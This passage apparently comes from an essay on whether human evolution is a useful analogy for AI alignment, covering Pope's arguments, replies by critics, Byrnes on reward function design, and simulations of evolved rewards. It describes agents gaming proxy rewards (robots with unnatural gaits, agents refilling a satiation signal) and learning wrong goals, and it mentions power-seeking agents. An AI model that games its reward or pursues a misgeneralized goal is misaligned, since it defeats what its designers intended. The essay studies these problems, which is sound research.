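Pope considers human learning a better guide to AI than evolution because human learning and AI training both change a mind directly, while evolution can do so only through genes. There are also billions of people to learn from, but the human species evolved only once. Pope roughly estimated that human learning should get about 60% of the weight as evidence and evolution about 4%, but later put more weight on results from machine learning.

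Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so people did not vary in how much they valued it, and selection needs variation. Similarly, none of the weights in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation gives a reward for having a child, so no forager could have inherited the fitness-based reward, however useful it might have been.

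In a follow-up, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope adds that people today are new learners, trained by similar reward systems on different experiences, rather than ancestral humans moved into a new environment. Pope contrasts them with an AI that finishes training and then meets new situations. Pope also claims that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress if we understand why human abilities took off and the same cause does not apply to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

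Other critics dispute that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence has greatly increased the human population. This growth shows that people's rewards have worked well so far, but not that people pursue fitness. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that fitness measures the strength of selection and was never selection's target. Fitness was a target in Singh and colleagues' simulated searches, but not in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation.

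Byrnes also treats inborn drives, such as disliking pain and wanting food when hungry, as the brain's reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two systems, one that learns during life and another, mostly hardwired, that sets goals and reward signals. If engineers build AI this way, they will have to write the hardwired part. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes therefore calls for research into which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. The companion post, *Reward Function Design*, suggests studying human social instincts because they seem to show that such reward functions exist.

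Experiments with populations can help explain how such instincts might evolve. In Wang and colleagues' games, selection favored concern for others when generous agents played together or the whole group shared a reward network. But a reward that evolved under those conditions might not produce the same behavior in a different learner in a different society.

### Which gap the experiments measure

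The experiments on evolving rewards bear mainly on the aim-to-reward gap. Researchers can read the reward function and count the meals or descendants, so they can measure what difference the gap makes. They found that the gap can be useful, which matters particularly for the evolution analogy. The bird that could not see its worm ate more than 8,000 times as often with the best reward as with the fitness-based one. So selection didn't necessarily fail just because people's inborn rewards differ from fitness. Those rewards may have been the best available for ancestors who knew nothing about genes. But such rewards can stop working when conditions change. Contraception, for example, weakened the link between sex and children without removing the reward for sex.

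Two experiments from 2026 show how proxies can fail in other settings. The robots with unnatural gaits in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show the aim-to-reward gap, because they did collect the benchmark's reward. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that kept refilling their satiation signal are a less clear case. Like the Ents with fixed rewards, they failed partly because they did not find the most rewarding behavior, which alone does not show what they had learned to pursue.

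People provide some evidence of a reward-to-goal gap. Pope imagines a button that would give someone as much reward as possible but kill a family member, and expects most people to refuse to press it. They would be acting on values learned from past rewards instead of seeking the most reward. This example suggests that a reward-to-goal gap is not always harmful.

Stopping learning early can protect an agent from a bad reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers whether designers should stop updating an AI's desires before they match a flawed reward too closely. A forager that stopped learning while it still ate both kinds of berry would do better on the new plants than one that learned to eat only sweet berries. But this depends on when learning stops. Bailey's Ents had already learned to collect coins when their learning stopped, and they died out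 sooner than Ents that kept learning. A comment on *Reward Function Design* notes the opposite problem, that an agent might learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward function.

The experiments on evolving rewards barely test the gap between an agent's reward and the goal it learns. Most measure fitness or behavior while the agents are still learning, so an agent that has learned the wrong goal may still correct it. Bailey turned learning off in some populations, but then changed only the number of coins, which can't distinguish agents that pursue coins from agents that pursue something that usually occurs with them.

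An experimenter could directly test what a forager has learned to pursue by training it in a world where food always lies beside a red wall, then turning off its learning and moving the food into the open. If the forager goes to the bare wall while food is in plain view, it has learned to pursue the wall. Repeating the test with several evolved reward functions that lead to equal fitness in the original world would show whether some of them make this mistake less likely.
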